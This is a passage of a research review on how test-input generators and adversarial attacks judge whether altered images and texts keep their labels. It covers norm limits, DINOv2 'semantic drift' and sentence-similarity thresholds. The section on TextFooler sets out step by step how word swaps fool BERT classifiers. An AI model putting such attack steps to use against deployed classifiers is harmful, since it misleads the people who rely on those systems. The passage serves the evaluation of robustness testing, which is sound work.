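The 55% in the first row is probably too high for the 70% rule. The paper also reports that 34 of the 100 images kept their label and 18 produced no consensus, which would bring the total to 107. An earlier version, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), reports that 48 images changed label, 34 kept it and 18 produced no consensus. The 55% may count every image for which a new digit was the most common answer, whether or not it met the 70% rule.

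The difference between the algorithm and the researcher matters more. Within the limit of 0.4, the algorithm turned 37% of digits into a different digit, while the researcher, using an image editor, did so for 88% of the digits they tried. An automatic search that finds few changed labels is therefore weak evidence that a limit is safe.

Researchers had certified a classifier at this same limit of 0.4 by proving that, for at least 87% of the test digits, no change within the limit would alter the classifier's correct answer. The proof is sound, but it assumes the original label is still correct for every altered image. On the 100 images that the algorithm had altered by up to 0.4, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people 63% of the time. On the hand-altered images, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

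The 2019 version describes a simple classifier that shows how this can happen. It first turns each pixel black if its brightness is below 0.5 and white if it is above. This removes most noise, and it hardly affects ordinary digits because most MNIST pixels are already close to 0 or 1. But it also removes a new stroke with a brightness of 0.4, which people can see clearly against black. Such a stroke can make people see a 1 as a 4 without changing the black and white image that the classifier uses.

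Counting failures against the seed's label favors a network that misses these changes. Of the 37 digits whose label changed for people at the 0.4 limit, the ordinary network gave about 19 the same label as people did, and a tester would count all 19 as failures. Binary-ABS would have only about 3 such failures, because it seldom gave the new label. The ordinary network is fragile in other ways, since attacks within the same limit reduced its accuracy on the original labels to 0%.

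### Failures on small colour photographs

Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image collection for which classifiers could already withstand large changes, and they expected the problem to spread as other classifiers improved. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues found it in CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). They attacked their most robust classifier by changing each pixel by at most 8/255, the standard limit for CIFAR-10 and about 0.03 on the same brightness scale. The classifier got 2,629 of the 10,000 altered images wrong.

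Three members of the team and GPT-4 then labelled those 2,629 images. The researchers accepted an image as valid if two of the four gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images, or 28% of the apparent failures, were invalid. In 39% of the 727, most of the people gave the classifier's answer instead of the original label, so those images had probably changed class. The raters were few and belonged to the team, and they misread some of the unaltered pictures, which are small and blurred. Still, they were about 25 percentage points less accurate on the altered versions, so blur alone can't explain the result.

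### A perfect distance would be a classifier

A pixel limit is a crude measure, and a better distance might separate harmless changes from changes of label. Tramèr and colleagues also asked what a perfect one would require. They call a distance aligned with human labels if every image is closer to all images with its own label than to any image with a different one. If x and x₁ have the same label and x₂ has another, then

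dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂)

They prove that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as constructing a classifier that agrees with people on every input. Given such a distance and one labelled example of each class, a classifier can give any new image the label of the nearest example. The example from the image's own class is always nearest, so the label is always right. Conversely, a perfect classifier provides an aligned distance, which is 0 if the classifier gives two images the same label and 1 if it doesn't.

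Four images illustrate the argument: a 5 and a 3, each on a black background and on a grey one. Suppose that changing the digit moves an image 5 units in one direction, and changing the background moves it 12 units at a right angle, roughly as in the earlier pixel calculation. The tester has labels for the 5 on black and the 3 on grey, and uses straight-line distance to label the other two.

| Unlabelled image | Distance to the 5 on black | Distance to the 3 on grey | Label of the nearest example |
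|---|---|---|---|
| 5 on grey | 12 | 5 | 3 (wrong) |
| 3 on black | 5 | 12 | 5 (wrong) |

A distance that ignored the background would be 0 between the two 5s, 0 between the two 3s and 5 between a 5 and a 3, so the nearest example would always have the right label. But to compute this distance, a program must separate differences in the digit from differences in the background, and a program that can do this can already read the digit.

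The result applies only if the inequality holds for every possible image, including strange ones that no collection contains. The classifier also needs an example of an unreadable image to recognise others. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that in general "we cannot hope to have such a distance function", since a distance that is right about labels everywhere must contain as much knowledge of the task as a classifier. The proof doesn't rule out a useful approximation, because very good classifiers exist, and a tester could use a strong one to check inputs for a weaker one.

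The same reasoning applies to a validator with a threshold. If it accepted a pair of images exactly when both had the same label, a tester could label any new image by pairing it with one seed from each class and checking which pair the validator accepted.

### Limits that are too loose and too tight

For a given seed, let ε* be the distance to the nearest image that people read as a different class. A limit of ε* or more accepts that image. If the distance is misaligned at this seed, some harmless changes lie beyond ε*, so any limit below ε* rejects them. In the four-image example, when the seed is the black-background 5, ε* equals 5. A limit of 4 rejects the grey-background 5, and a limit of 12 accepts both it and the black-background 3. No limit accepts the grey-background 5 and rejects the black-background 3.

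A limit below ε* doesn't guarantee a valid image either, because ε* doesn't account for unreadable images, and one of them may be even closer to the seed. The value of ε* also varies between seeds. The 2019 version reports that some pairs of digits were easier to turn into each other than others, and says that it may be hard to set a single limit for a whole collection. A limit that is safe for every seed has to be low enough for the most easily altered one, so it will be needlessly strict for the rest.

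The same choice arises with perceptual metrics. *A Copula-based Semantics-Structure Minimization Framework for QoS Guaranteed Wireless Communications* (2025) reports an SSIM of 0.8447 for changes in brightness and gamma (a brightness curve) that left an image's content intact. The SSIM threshold of 0.95 that Merabishvili and colleagues used would reject such an image. Conversely, *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) warns that an image can have a low LPIPS distance from the original even if a small detail that matters for the task is distorted, but it reports no experiment testing this.

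### Restricting the kinds of change

A tester could reply that a distance only has to work for images the generator can produce. Suppose a generator only brightens the whole picture. People can label examples at increasing brightness, and the tester can set the limit just below the level at which they start to have trouble. In the four-image example, a generator that changes only the background can never produce a 3, so a limit of 12 is safe even though a 3 lies at distance 5.

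This reply is correct, but the label is safe mainly because the generator cannot redraw the digit. The distance only detects when an otherwise harmless kind of change has become too strong. The approach works if the distance grows with the strength of the change and people have checked images near the limit. It doesn't extend to SINVAD or Feature Perturbations, which can change the shape of a digit.

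A distance limit may also fail when only the method of choosing the change is different. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) altered photographs of animals within a Euclidean distance of 30 and asked people to choose among nine categories. Random changes of this size don't affect people's answers, so a tester who checked the limit with random noise would have found it safe. Changes designed to fool an ordinary network also had very little effect. But when the changes were designed with a network trained to resist attacks, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When these changes were aimed at a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, against about 11% by chance. People saw each picture for only 0.2 seconds, but the disruption was much the same with viewing times of up to 0.8 seconds.

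A learned distance can separate common types of image damage from changes of label better than a pixel limit can. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) applied 30 types of damage, such as blur, noise and fog, at five strengths to 5,000 ImageNet photographs. They treated all of this damage as harmless. To represent a change of label, they replaced one photograph with another from a different class. No limit on the largest change to any pixel (ℓ∞) could exclude the replacements without excluding many of the harmless changes. A limit on DreamSim, a distance trained on people's judgements of which images look alike, excluded the replacements and kept most types of damage.

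Muthukumar and colleagues obtained similar results with their own distance, which measures how far a change moves an image towards training photographs from other classes. It needs no similarity judgements but needs labelled examples of every class, which fits the argument that a better distance requires knowledge of the task.

However, their comparison is much easier than the one a tester faces. It uses average distances for each type of damage, and a completely different photograph is far easier to detect than a 5 with one stroke moved. Nobody appears to have repeated the human study of minimally altered digits using LPIPS or DreamSim to limit the size of the edit, so it is unknown how often such an edit would pass.

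## Cosine distance as a measure of semantic drift in images

Another learned distance uses DINOv2, an image model trained on photographs without labels or captions. In *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026) call the cosine distance between DINOv2's embeddings of a seed and a generated image "semantic drift". They use it to compare their test input generator, LATTE, with SINVAD and Mimicry, and report that LATTE finds more failures with less drift. They report no human labels for the generated images, so the drift figures are their main evidence that the images stayed close in meaning to their seeds.

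### How LATTE makes an image

LATTE uses a VQ-VAE, an autoencoder that represents every image with entries from a fixed list of codes. It makes each test image in four steps:

1. Pick a real image from a different class, the anchor, and encode the seed and the anchor as latent vectors.
2. Divide the straight line between the two vectors into ten equal parts, and move the seed's vector three parts of the way towards the anchor.
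3. Replace the result with the nearest codes on the list, and decode these into an image.
4. Give the image to the network under test, and count a failure if the prediction differs from the one for the seed.

If the seed's vector were (0, 0) and the anchor's were (10, 20), the moved vector would be (3, 6). LATTE makes one such move for each seed-anchor pair, without using the network under test. Mimicry refines each image over many rounds.

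Moving the seed toward the anchor may change its label. Suppose the seed is a 5 and the anchor is a 3. After all ten parts of the move, the output would be a copy of the 3, so the image stops being a 5 somewhere along the way. Duan and colleagues set the maximum at five parts because they noticed that the images increasingly resembled the anchor beyond that point. They chose three as the default because the number of failures levelled off at about three or four while the drift kept growing. Neither observation shows when people would stop recognizing the image as a 5.

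Changed labels would inflate failure diversity as well as the failure count. Duan and colleagues measure diversity as the number of different new predictions the network makes for images from one seed. LATTE draws anchors from every other class, so if some images generated from a 5 became 3s and others became 8s, a network that read them all correctly would raise this score.

Duan and colleagues treat a changed prediction as a sign that the network's decisions are unstable under small changes that preserve meaning, not as proof of an error. This interpretation requires the changes to preserve meaning. The researchers cite the drift measurements as one of their safeguards against invalid images.

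### Lower drift on average

The comparison started from 100 seeds that the network under test had classified correctly. The table gives each generator's average drift, followed by the standard deviation.

| Generator | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| LATTE | 0.112 ± 0.052 | 0.103 ± 0.053 | 0.066 ± 0.046 |
| SINVAD | 0.135 ± 0.056 | 0.124 ± 0.055 | 0.093 ± 0.048 |
| Mimicry | 0.159 ± 0.067 | 0.142 ± 0.060 | 0.114 ± 0.051 |

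LATTE has the lowest average drift on all three collections, and the other two rank in the same order each time. This is reasonable evidence that LATTE's images stay closer to their seeds in DINOv2's embedding space. Duan and colleagues accurately define drift as a "seed-relative proximity measure". Elsewhere they call the default setting's distances reasonable and say that it balances fault-finding with "semantic consistency". To support this, they would need to know what distance is compatible with an unchanged meaning.

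The distances for LATTE and SINVAD also overlap widely, which can't be seen from the averages. On MNIST, the standard deviations are roughly half the averages, so they probably describe the spread among single images rather than the variation between repeated runs. If the distances are roughly normally distributed, a random LATTE digit has drifted further than a random SINVAD digit about 38% of the time. SINVAD is also a weak baseline, since people found that little more than half of its handwritten digits kept their label.

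A generator with a lower average drift could even change more labels. Suppose one generator modifies 100 images of the digit 5. It turns 10 of them into clean 3s by moving a single stroke, with a drift of 0.10 each, and makes harmless changes to the other 90, with a drift of 0.11 each. Its average drift is 0.109, and ten of its images now have the wrong label. A second generator puts all of its 5s on a grey background, with a drift of 0.16 each, and all of its labels are still correct.

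These distances are invented, but there is some evidence that embeddings of this family respond strongly to changes that leave the object the same. *InstructBooth* (2023) used DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, to score generated pictures of a particular teddy bear. Pictures that copied the original bear's appearance scored higher than pictures of the bear in a new pose, even though a bear in the higher-scoring group had three legs. The comparison covers only seven images per method, and the researchers had a reason to fault the metric because their own generator got the lower scores. *Lost in Translation* (2024) gives examples where moving a photograph by one pixel changed which other image was nearest to it in DINOv2's embedding space. If two candidates were almost tied, a very small change in distance could cause this, but it still shows that a ranking by distance can depend on a change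 no person would notice.

The drift on MNIST rises to about 0.29 when LATTE moves five parts of the way, and on ImageNet it stays below 0.18. The rise is expected, since a longer move should take the image further from its seed. It doesn't show how many labels the move from three parts to five makes wrong.

The failure counts at the default setting are also inconsistent. LeNet-5, a digit classifier, has 2,875 failures in the main comparison but over 4,300 at the same setting in the experiment that varies the length of the move. The first count has a standard deviation of about 119 over ten runs, so chance can't explain the gap. The drift figures match between the two experiments, as do the failure counts for ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier.

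The total number of images is also unclear. Duan and colleagues say in one place that they generated 10,000 images for each of the 100 seeds, and in another that they generated 10,000 in total. The 2,875 failures are therefore either about 0.3% of LATTE's digits or about 29%. The higher rate would need explaining, because LeNet-5 misclassifies only 1.3% of ordinary test digits. LATTE may be good at finding the classifier's weaknesses, or many of the digits may have become ambiguous or changed meaning. Duan and colleagues found that the classifier was less certain about LATTE's digits than about the other generators' digits, which fits both explanations.

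### How far apart are real images?

A drift of 0.112 would be easier to interpret alongside the usual distances between two real 5s and between a real 5 and a real 3. An output at 0.112 has moved only a little if a 5 and a 3 are normally 0.40 apart, but if many real 3s lie within 0.10 of a 5, the average LATTE output is further from its seed than those 3s are from the 5. Duan and colleagues report neither distance, and nobody appears to have published them for DINOv2 on handwritten digits.

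The closest published comparison concerns photographs of skin lesions. In *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training*, Kumarasinghe, Bui and Ghanbarzadeh (2026) wanted to remove generated images that were near copies of a real training photograph, so they needed to know how to interpret a given DINOv2 cosine. Some lesions appeared in more than one of their 8,012 real photographs, which let them check how often two photographs with a high cosine showed the same lesion. They collected every pair of photographs with a cosine of at least 0.90, which is a drift of at most 0.10.

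There were 117,751 such pairs, and only 776 (0.66%) showed the same lesion. The average cosine between a photograph and its nearest neighbour was 0.905. A drift of just under 0.10, close to LATTE's averages on MNIST and CIFAR-10, is therefore an ordinary distance between a skin photograph and its nearest neighbour, which usually shows a different lesion. At a threshold of 0.97, 96.2% of the remaining pairs showed the same lesion, but Kumarasinghe and colleagues would have missed well over half of the 776 same-lesion pairs by using it.

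Showing the same lesion is a stricter condition than having the same diagnosis, so the 0.66% does not measure how often labels were preserved. The study does show that the meaning of a cosine depends heavily on the collection. A cosine of 0.90 would be exceptional among more varied pictures. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) compares generated images with paired reference images, and the DINOv2 cosines in its low-similarity baseline cluster near zero. Handwritten digits are probably more like the skin photographs, because they all show a few white strokes on black. If so, the distances between them are all small, and 0.112 may be large for this collection.

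How closely DINOv2's distances follow class labels also varies with the task. *IsoCLIP* (2026), which presents a method for comparing images with CLIP, includes a small test in which DINOv2 ranks a collection of pictures by similarity to a query picture. DINOv2's mean average precision, which would be 100 if every picture of the query's class came first, was 67.0 on bird species but only 22.3 on car models. On the cars, pictures of other models often ranked ahead of pictures of the right one, so a fixed distance limit loose enough to accept the right model would often accept other models too.

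*Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) reports a related result for two newer CLIP-style models, SigLIP and SigLIP2. In both, many pairs of images from the same class are less similar than some pairs from different classes, so no single threshold can sort all the pairs correctly. Training that only compares images with text does not fully explain this overlap, because SigLIP2's training also compares images with images.

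Even a full set of distances between real digits would be an imperfect guide to LATTE. Two people's 5s differ in slant, size and thickness, while a LATTE digit keeps much of its seed's style. A 5 that has just turned into a 3 may therefore be closer to its seed than another person's 5 is. The digits that Tramèr and colleagues altered by hand would make a better reference, because people have already confirmed which of them changed label. Their DINOv2 distances from the originals would show how small the drift can be when the label is lost. It would be more direct to have people label LATTE's misclassified outputs after each of the five possible moves and compare the share of preserved labels with the drift.

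Some of the drift may also come from the VQ-VAE, which doesn't reproduce its input exactly. A seed that LATTE encoded and decoded without moving would already lie some distance from the original. The experiment on the length of the move begins at one part rather than zero, so it doesn't separate this reconstruction error from the drift caused by the move.

*Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) gives cosine similarity a reference point by reporting the DINOv2 similarity of two images as a percentile among all pairs in its collection, so a random pair is at the 50th percentile on average. A tester could likewise report that an output is closer to its seed than 99% of real pairs are to each other. This would make results on digits and photographs easier to compare, but an output could still be in the top 1% even if one small stroke had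 changed its label.

Other papers also use such distances to check meaning. *Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models* (2026) treats the DINOv2 cosine distance between whole images as "global semantic drift". *A paired synthetic construction-site image dataset for robust computer vision* (2026) accepts generated scenes with rain, snow, fog or darkness only if the cosine between embeddings from DINOv3, a later model, is at least 0.85. The paper bases this threshold on the distribution of cosines and on how many images each candidate threshold would keep. As with SelfOracle's threshold, the rate of false acceptances is unknown.

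### Why a cosine has no fixed scale

Cosine distances depend on the collection partly because of where its embeddings lie relative to the origin. For example, the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0. If all images in the collection also share some property, such as a black background, that adds 5 to both numbers, the embeddings become (6, 5) and (5, 6), with a cosine of 60/61, or about 0.98. The difference between the two embeddings is the same, but the cosine distance has fallen from 1 to about 0.02.

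Embeddings with a large shared part point in nearly the same direction and form a narrow cone. Researchers first described this for language models. *IsoScore* (2021) recounts Ethayarajh's 2019 finding that the average cosine between random pairs can approach 1 in some of these models, and adds that this average depends heavily on how far the centre of the embeddings is from zero. Subtracting the average embedding first brings the average cosine to about 0, however the embeddings are spread. DINOv2 is a transformer, and *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) reports that transformers for several kinds of data have average cosines well above those of evenly spread vectors. The near-zero baseline for generated images suggests that DINOv2 doesn't always crowd its embeddings together, but a collection of similar pictures can still occupy a narrow cone.

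Duan and colleagues' formula doesn't subtract the average embedding, so a drift of 0.112 could be a small part of the range that digits cover, or most of it. For the same reason, their figures can't be compared with CAGFuzz's limit of 0.9. LATTE's average digit has a cosine of 0.888, which falls below that limit, but 0.9 may represent a very different degree of similarity in VGG-19, the network CAGFuzz uses.

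Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, found a deeper problem in models that recommend products. Such a model learns one list of numbers for each user and one for each item. It predicts how much a user will like an item by multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding the results. If a user has the list (1, 1) and two items have (4, 1) and (4, −1), the predictions are 5 and 3, and the cosine between the items is 15/17, or about 0.88.

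Multiplying the first entry of the user's list by 4 and dividing the first entry of each item's list by 4 gives (4, 1) for the user and (1, 1) and (1, −1) for the items. The predictions are still 5 and 3, but the cosine between the items is now 0, so their cosine distance has risen from 0.12 to 1.

Steck and colleagues prove that one common way of training these models does not determine the scaling, so the cosines are arbitrary. In an extreme case, a permissible scaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of 0. Another training method, which penalizes large numbers in the two sets of lists separately, produces unique cosines, though whether these best match similarity in meaning is an open question. They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known groups, and found that different reasonable scalings gave very different patterns of similarity between the same items.

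The proof covers only linear models. Steck and colleagues expect similar or larger problems in deep networks, where layers may be scaled differently, but they don't demonstrate this. Everyone who uses the same released DINOv2 model gets the same cosines for the same images, but another training run could produce an equally capable model that gives different ones.

Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the fault lies in the training and that cosine similarity itself is sound. If training keeps every item's embedding at length 1, the embeddings normally can't be rescaled without breaking that condition, so their scale isn't arbitrary. Bouhsine concedes that adjusting the lengths after training doesn't help, because the arbitrary scaling has already changed the directions.

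The proof in the reply overlooks some special arrangements of embeddings, where rescaling changes the cosine but keeps every length at 1. For example, (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) have length 1 and a cosine of 0. Rescaling turns them into (0.87, 0.50) and (0.87, −0.50), which also have length 1 but a cosine of 0.5. But with many varied items, such a rescaling usually won't keep every length at 1, so the reply is right about most practical cases.

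Bouhsine cites CLIP as a model that avoids the problem, because its training compares embeddings of length 1. This makes the scale less arbitrary, but the cosine may still miss differences that matter to a person.

### Different pictures with nearly identical embeddings

In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong and colleagues (2024) searched two large image collections for pairs that were almost the same by CLIP's measure (cosine above 0.95) but much less alike by DINOv2's (cosine below 0.6). They then wrote 300 simple questions about the visible differences in 150 pairs, such as whether a dog is facing left or right. People answered 95.7% correctly.

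The differences fell into nine groups, including orientation, the number of objects, their positions, their colour, written text, and the presence of a feature. Many of them would not change an image's class, since a dog facing the other way is still a dog, but they would matter for a network that counts objects or reads signs. A tester who accepted every altered image with a CLIP cosine above 0.95, which looks like a strict limit, could therefore accept changes that make the expected answer wrong.

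The pairs can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because Tong and colleagues selected them for the disagreement between the two models. They also don't show that DINOv2 is the safer choice. The search required a low DINOv2 cosine, so it excluded visibly different pictures with a high DINOv2 cosine. Finding those would require a search with the two models swapped.

Later work has tried to repair CLIP with further training. *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) brought CLIP's embeddings closer to DINOv2's and tested three versions on a related set of pairs, where the model must match two pictures with two descriptions. Accuracy rose by only 2 to 3 percentage points. *un²CLIP* (2025) reports better results on the same test than the original CLIP and an earlier repair method.

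*Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (Li, Koh and Du, 2024) argues that CLIP's image network often records the missing detail, but that comparing single embeddings fails to use it. The paper compares CLIP with LLaVA-1.5, a language model that answers questions about pictures and uses CLIP's image network unchanged. On the pairs from *Eyes Wide Shut?*, CLIP matched both pictures to the right descriptions 14% of the time and LLaVA-1.5 36%, where guessing would achieve 25%. On pictures that differ only in whether an object is to the left or right of another, CLIP scored 1.9% and LLaVA-1.5 scored 93.2%.

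CLIP's image network produces one embedding for the whole picture and several hundred for small patches of it. CLIP compares only the whole-picture embedding, while LLaVA-1.5 uses the patch embeddings. When Li and colleagues retrained a version of LLaVA-1.5 with only the whole-picture embedding, its score on the left-or-right pairs fell from 68.9% to 8.7%. These tests match pictures with text, so they are indirect evidence about comparing two pictures, but they suggest that a single embedding can lose a local detail or make it hard to recover.

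*Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models* applies the same idea to DINOv2. In addition to the distance between whole images, it computes a cosine distance for each of 1,369 patches and reports the average and the 95th and 99th percentiles. The high percentiles should make a moved stroke in a digit easier to detect than a single whole-image distance would. A bright spot beside the digit would also raise them, so the tester would still have to find out which change had occurred.

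## Sentence similarity as a check on altered text

Changing one word can affect a text as much as moving one stroke affects a digit. Researchers who test text classifiers have long used cosine thresholds to keep altered texts close to their originals. In one study, researchers asked people how strict the thresholds need to be.

### How TextFooler replaces words

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, a program that replaces words in a text until a classifier changes its answer. For a film review that the classifier correctly labels positive, it works as follows:

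1. Delete each word in turn, measure how far the classifier's confidence in "positive" falls, and rank the words by this drop. Skip function words such as "the".
2. For the top-ranked word, find up to 50 possible synonyms, which are the words with the nearest embeddings. Their cosine with the original word must be above 0.7.
3. Discard candidates that are a different part of speech.
4. Put each remaining candidate into the review. Compute the cosine between the old and new reviews with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a whole passage into one embedding, and discard candidates that fall below a set threshold.
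5. If any candidate changes the classifier's answer, choose the one with the highest sentence similarity and stop. Otherwise, keep the one that lowers the classifier's confidence most and move to the next word.

Jin and colleagues describe step 4 as a comparison with the original text, but their pseudocode compares each new version with the previous one. A program that followed the pseudocode could make a large change in several small steps, each of which passed the check.

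TextFooler cut the accuracy of BERT, a language model, on one-sentence film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5% by replacing about one word in six. Without the sentence-similarity check, accuracy fell to 6.2%. The check therefore stopped few attacks, though it removed some absurd replacements. In a remark about animated faces, TextFooler changed "expressive" to "affective" with the check and to "diction" without it.

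Two judges labelled a mix of original reviews and 100 altered ones, and their labels for the two versions agreed in 92% of cases. Jin and colleagues found that average sentence similarity fell almost linearly as the share of replaced words rose (r² = 0.94 for classification tasks). They concluded that sentence similarity and the share of replaced words are both useful measures of how much a text has changed. The result suggests that cosine similarity depends mostly on how many words change and much less on which ones.

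### Where people set the thresholds

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, distinguish four constraints that an altered text may have to meet: keeping its meaning, adding no grammatical errors, sharing most of its characters with the original, and looking unaltered to a reader. They point out that a text can keep its meaning and still need a different label. For example, replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves a sentence's meaning but changes the correct label for a classifier that separates modern from early modern English.

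Morris and colleagues then tested TextFooler and GeneticAttack, an earlier program that also swaps synonyms. For each program and collection of texts, they paired 100 altered texts with the originals, and ten people rated each pair from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) on whether the changes preserved the original meaning. The researchers required an average of 4, but TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's averaged 2.70.

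The wording of the question affects how people rate similarity. They tend to call two sentences "similar" if they share many words, even when the meanings differ. This may be why judges in Jin and colleagues' study gave the reviews TextFooler had altered an average of 0.91 out of 1 when asked to choose between "similar", "ambiguous" and "dissimilar".

An automatic grammar checker found new errors in 38% of the altered texts, and in 50% of those altered by TextFooler. People could tell altered one-sentence reviews from real ones 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In one review, TextFooler turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's classification changed from positive to negative, which a tester would count as a failure, although "negative" is arguably now correct.

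To find better thresholds, Morris and colleagues first asked people whether swapping one word for another would generally preserve a sentence's meaning, and chose a minimum cosine of 0.9 between the two words. They then generated texts using five minimum sentence cosines from 0.95 to 0.99 and repeated the survey. At 0.98, people agreed on average that the meaning was preserved. This threshold applies to a version of BERT trained to compare sentences and can't be reused for the Universal Sentence Encoder, because the same cosine can indicate different degrees of similarity in different models.

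The next table compares the original TextFooler with a version that uses both new thresholds and the grammar checker. Attack success is the share of texts for which the program found an alteration that fooled BERT.

| Texts | Meaning rating, original | Meaning rating, strict | Attack success, original | Attack success, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
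| Business reviews (Yelp) | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| One-sentence film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Sentence pairs (MultiNLI) | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

There is good evidence that stricter thresholds help. With them, people rated the meaning as better preserved in all three collections of reviews, and BERT was far less fragile than it had appeared under the original attack.

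However, an average rating of about 4 does not show the rate of false acceptances. If 80 texts score 4.5 and 20 score 2, the average is 4, even though a fifth of the texts have lost their meaning.

The sentence threshold also restricted the attack less than the word threshold did. When Morris and colleagues removed only the word threshold, attack success on the long film reviews rose from 13.9% to 87.1%, slightly above the original TextFooler's rate. The remaining threshold, a sentence cosine of 0.98, therefore hardly restricted the search. These reviews average 215 words, so replacing a few words probably changes the embedding very little. On the one-sentence reviews, success rose only to 52.9%.

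### Labels from 378 people

A rating of meaning is only indirect evidence about the label. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked people for the label itself. They used nine word-replacing programs, including TextFooler, to alter film and business reviews, and kept altered texts of at most 50 words that had fooled a sentiment classifier. Each of 378 participants labelled five altered texts and five originals as positive or negative, and nobody saw two versions of the same text.

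Participants gave the intended label to 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the originals. The rate for altered texts varied widely between programs. It was 55.4% for BAE and CLARE, only a little better than guessing. This may be because both use a language model to suggest replacements, and words with opposite meanings often fit the same context. The rate for TextFooler was 85.9%, which is not significantly below the rate for originals.

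TextFooler did much worse on the other questions. Participants judged 61.5% of its texts to be computer-altered, and rated how well the texts kept their meaning at 2.47 on a scale from 1 to 4. A review can lose much of its content and still be recognisably positive, so a low meaning rating doesn't prove that the sentiment label has changed.

Dyrmishi and colleagues also found that the number of replaced words had no effect on whether people gave the intended label. If the sentence cosine mostly follows the number of replaced words, as Jin and colleagues' averages suggest, it should be a poor predictor of whether people give that label.

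*Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) found in its survey of three programs that similarity scores from the Universal Sentence Encoder were consistent with people's ratings. People judged TextFooler's sentences the most similar to the originals, but another program preserved sentiment best. A tester who needs unchanged labels can therefore choose the wrong program by relying on a score that measures similarity well. *Elephant in the Room* (2020), which ran a comparable survey, acknowledges that its automatic metrics do not assess whether the sentiment stayed the same.

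### The cost in rejected inputs

From 9,595 one-sentence film reviews, TextFooler produced 7,382 texts that fooled BERT. The strict version produced 825, a reduction of 89%.

Many of the lost texts were probably usable. The human study suggests that about 86 of every 100 TextFooler outputs keep their sentiment label. The strict version produces about 11 texts for every 100 from the original. Even if all 11 keep their label, that leaves about 75 of the 89 lost texts (84%) that also kept theirs. The estimate is rough because the two studies used different samples and the strict version runs a new search under tighter limits instead of filtering the old results. The grammar checker accounts for little of the loss, since removing it raised attack success only from 10.6% to 11.6%.

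A tester who needs fluent text that keeps its full meaning has good reason to discard most of TextFooler's output. But if the test only requires the sentiment to stay the same, discarding that much would remove many genuine failures.

A strict threshold may also remove the most informative tests. *PSF-Med* (2026), which tests whether medical image models change their answers when someone rewords a question, warns that stricter thresholds would exclude more of the cases where models fail. It uses 0.90 as a compromise, though distance correlates only weakly with changed answers in its data (r = −0.09).

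### A review and its negation

A stricter threshold helps only if changes that reverse the label lower the cosine more than harmless changes do. Negation often has the opposite effect. Take the review "This film is worth seeing" and two altered versions:

- "This film is not worth seeing" reverses the label and shares all five of the original words.
- "I recommend watching it" keeps the label and shares none.

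Suppose an embedding only counted how often each word occurs. The original would have a cosine of 5/(√5 × √6), or about 0.91, with its negation and 0 with the paraphrase. Any threshold that accepted the paraphrase would also accept the negation. The problem is worse for longer texts. Adding "not" to a review of 20 different words gives a cosine of √(20/21), or about 0.976, and adding it to a review of 215 different words gives 0.998.

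Sentence encoders do better than word counts on the paraphrase, but they still tend to place a sentence close to its negation. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, attribute this to how encoders learn the meaning of words from the words around them. A statement and its negation usually appear in similar contexts.

TextFooler doesn't insert "not", but it can remove a negative word. It changed a film's description from "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", and BERT's prediction changed from negative to positive. The strict version found no acceptable way to alter that review.

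*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) uses nine embedding models to compare a headline with its negation and with a close paraphrase. The headline, "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", had a cosine similarity of 0.93 to 0.97 with its negation and 0.82 to 0.95 with the paraphrase. The negation scored higher in eight models and tied with the paraphrase in the ninth.

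More recent measurements show the same pattern:

- For "History of diabetes" and "No history of diabetes", *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) reports cosines of 0.82, 0.56 and 0.97 from three models.
- In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), adding "very well" to a long sentence about research grants gave a cosine of 0.96. Negating the sentence gave 0.98.
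- Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, reports 0.9608 for an instruction to withhold a study drug from patients with chest tightness and the same instruction with "administer" in place of "withhold".

### How far newer models have reduced the problem

Newer models recognise negation more often when they only have to rank sentences. In one test Cao used, a model must pick the correct paraphrase from three sentences containing negations and antonyms. Two older models averaged 33%, the same as guessing, while eight newer ones averaged 59%. The best model, built on a large language model, scored 82%.

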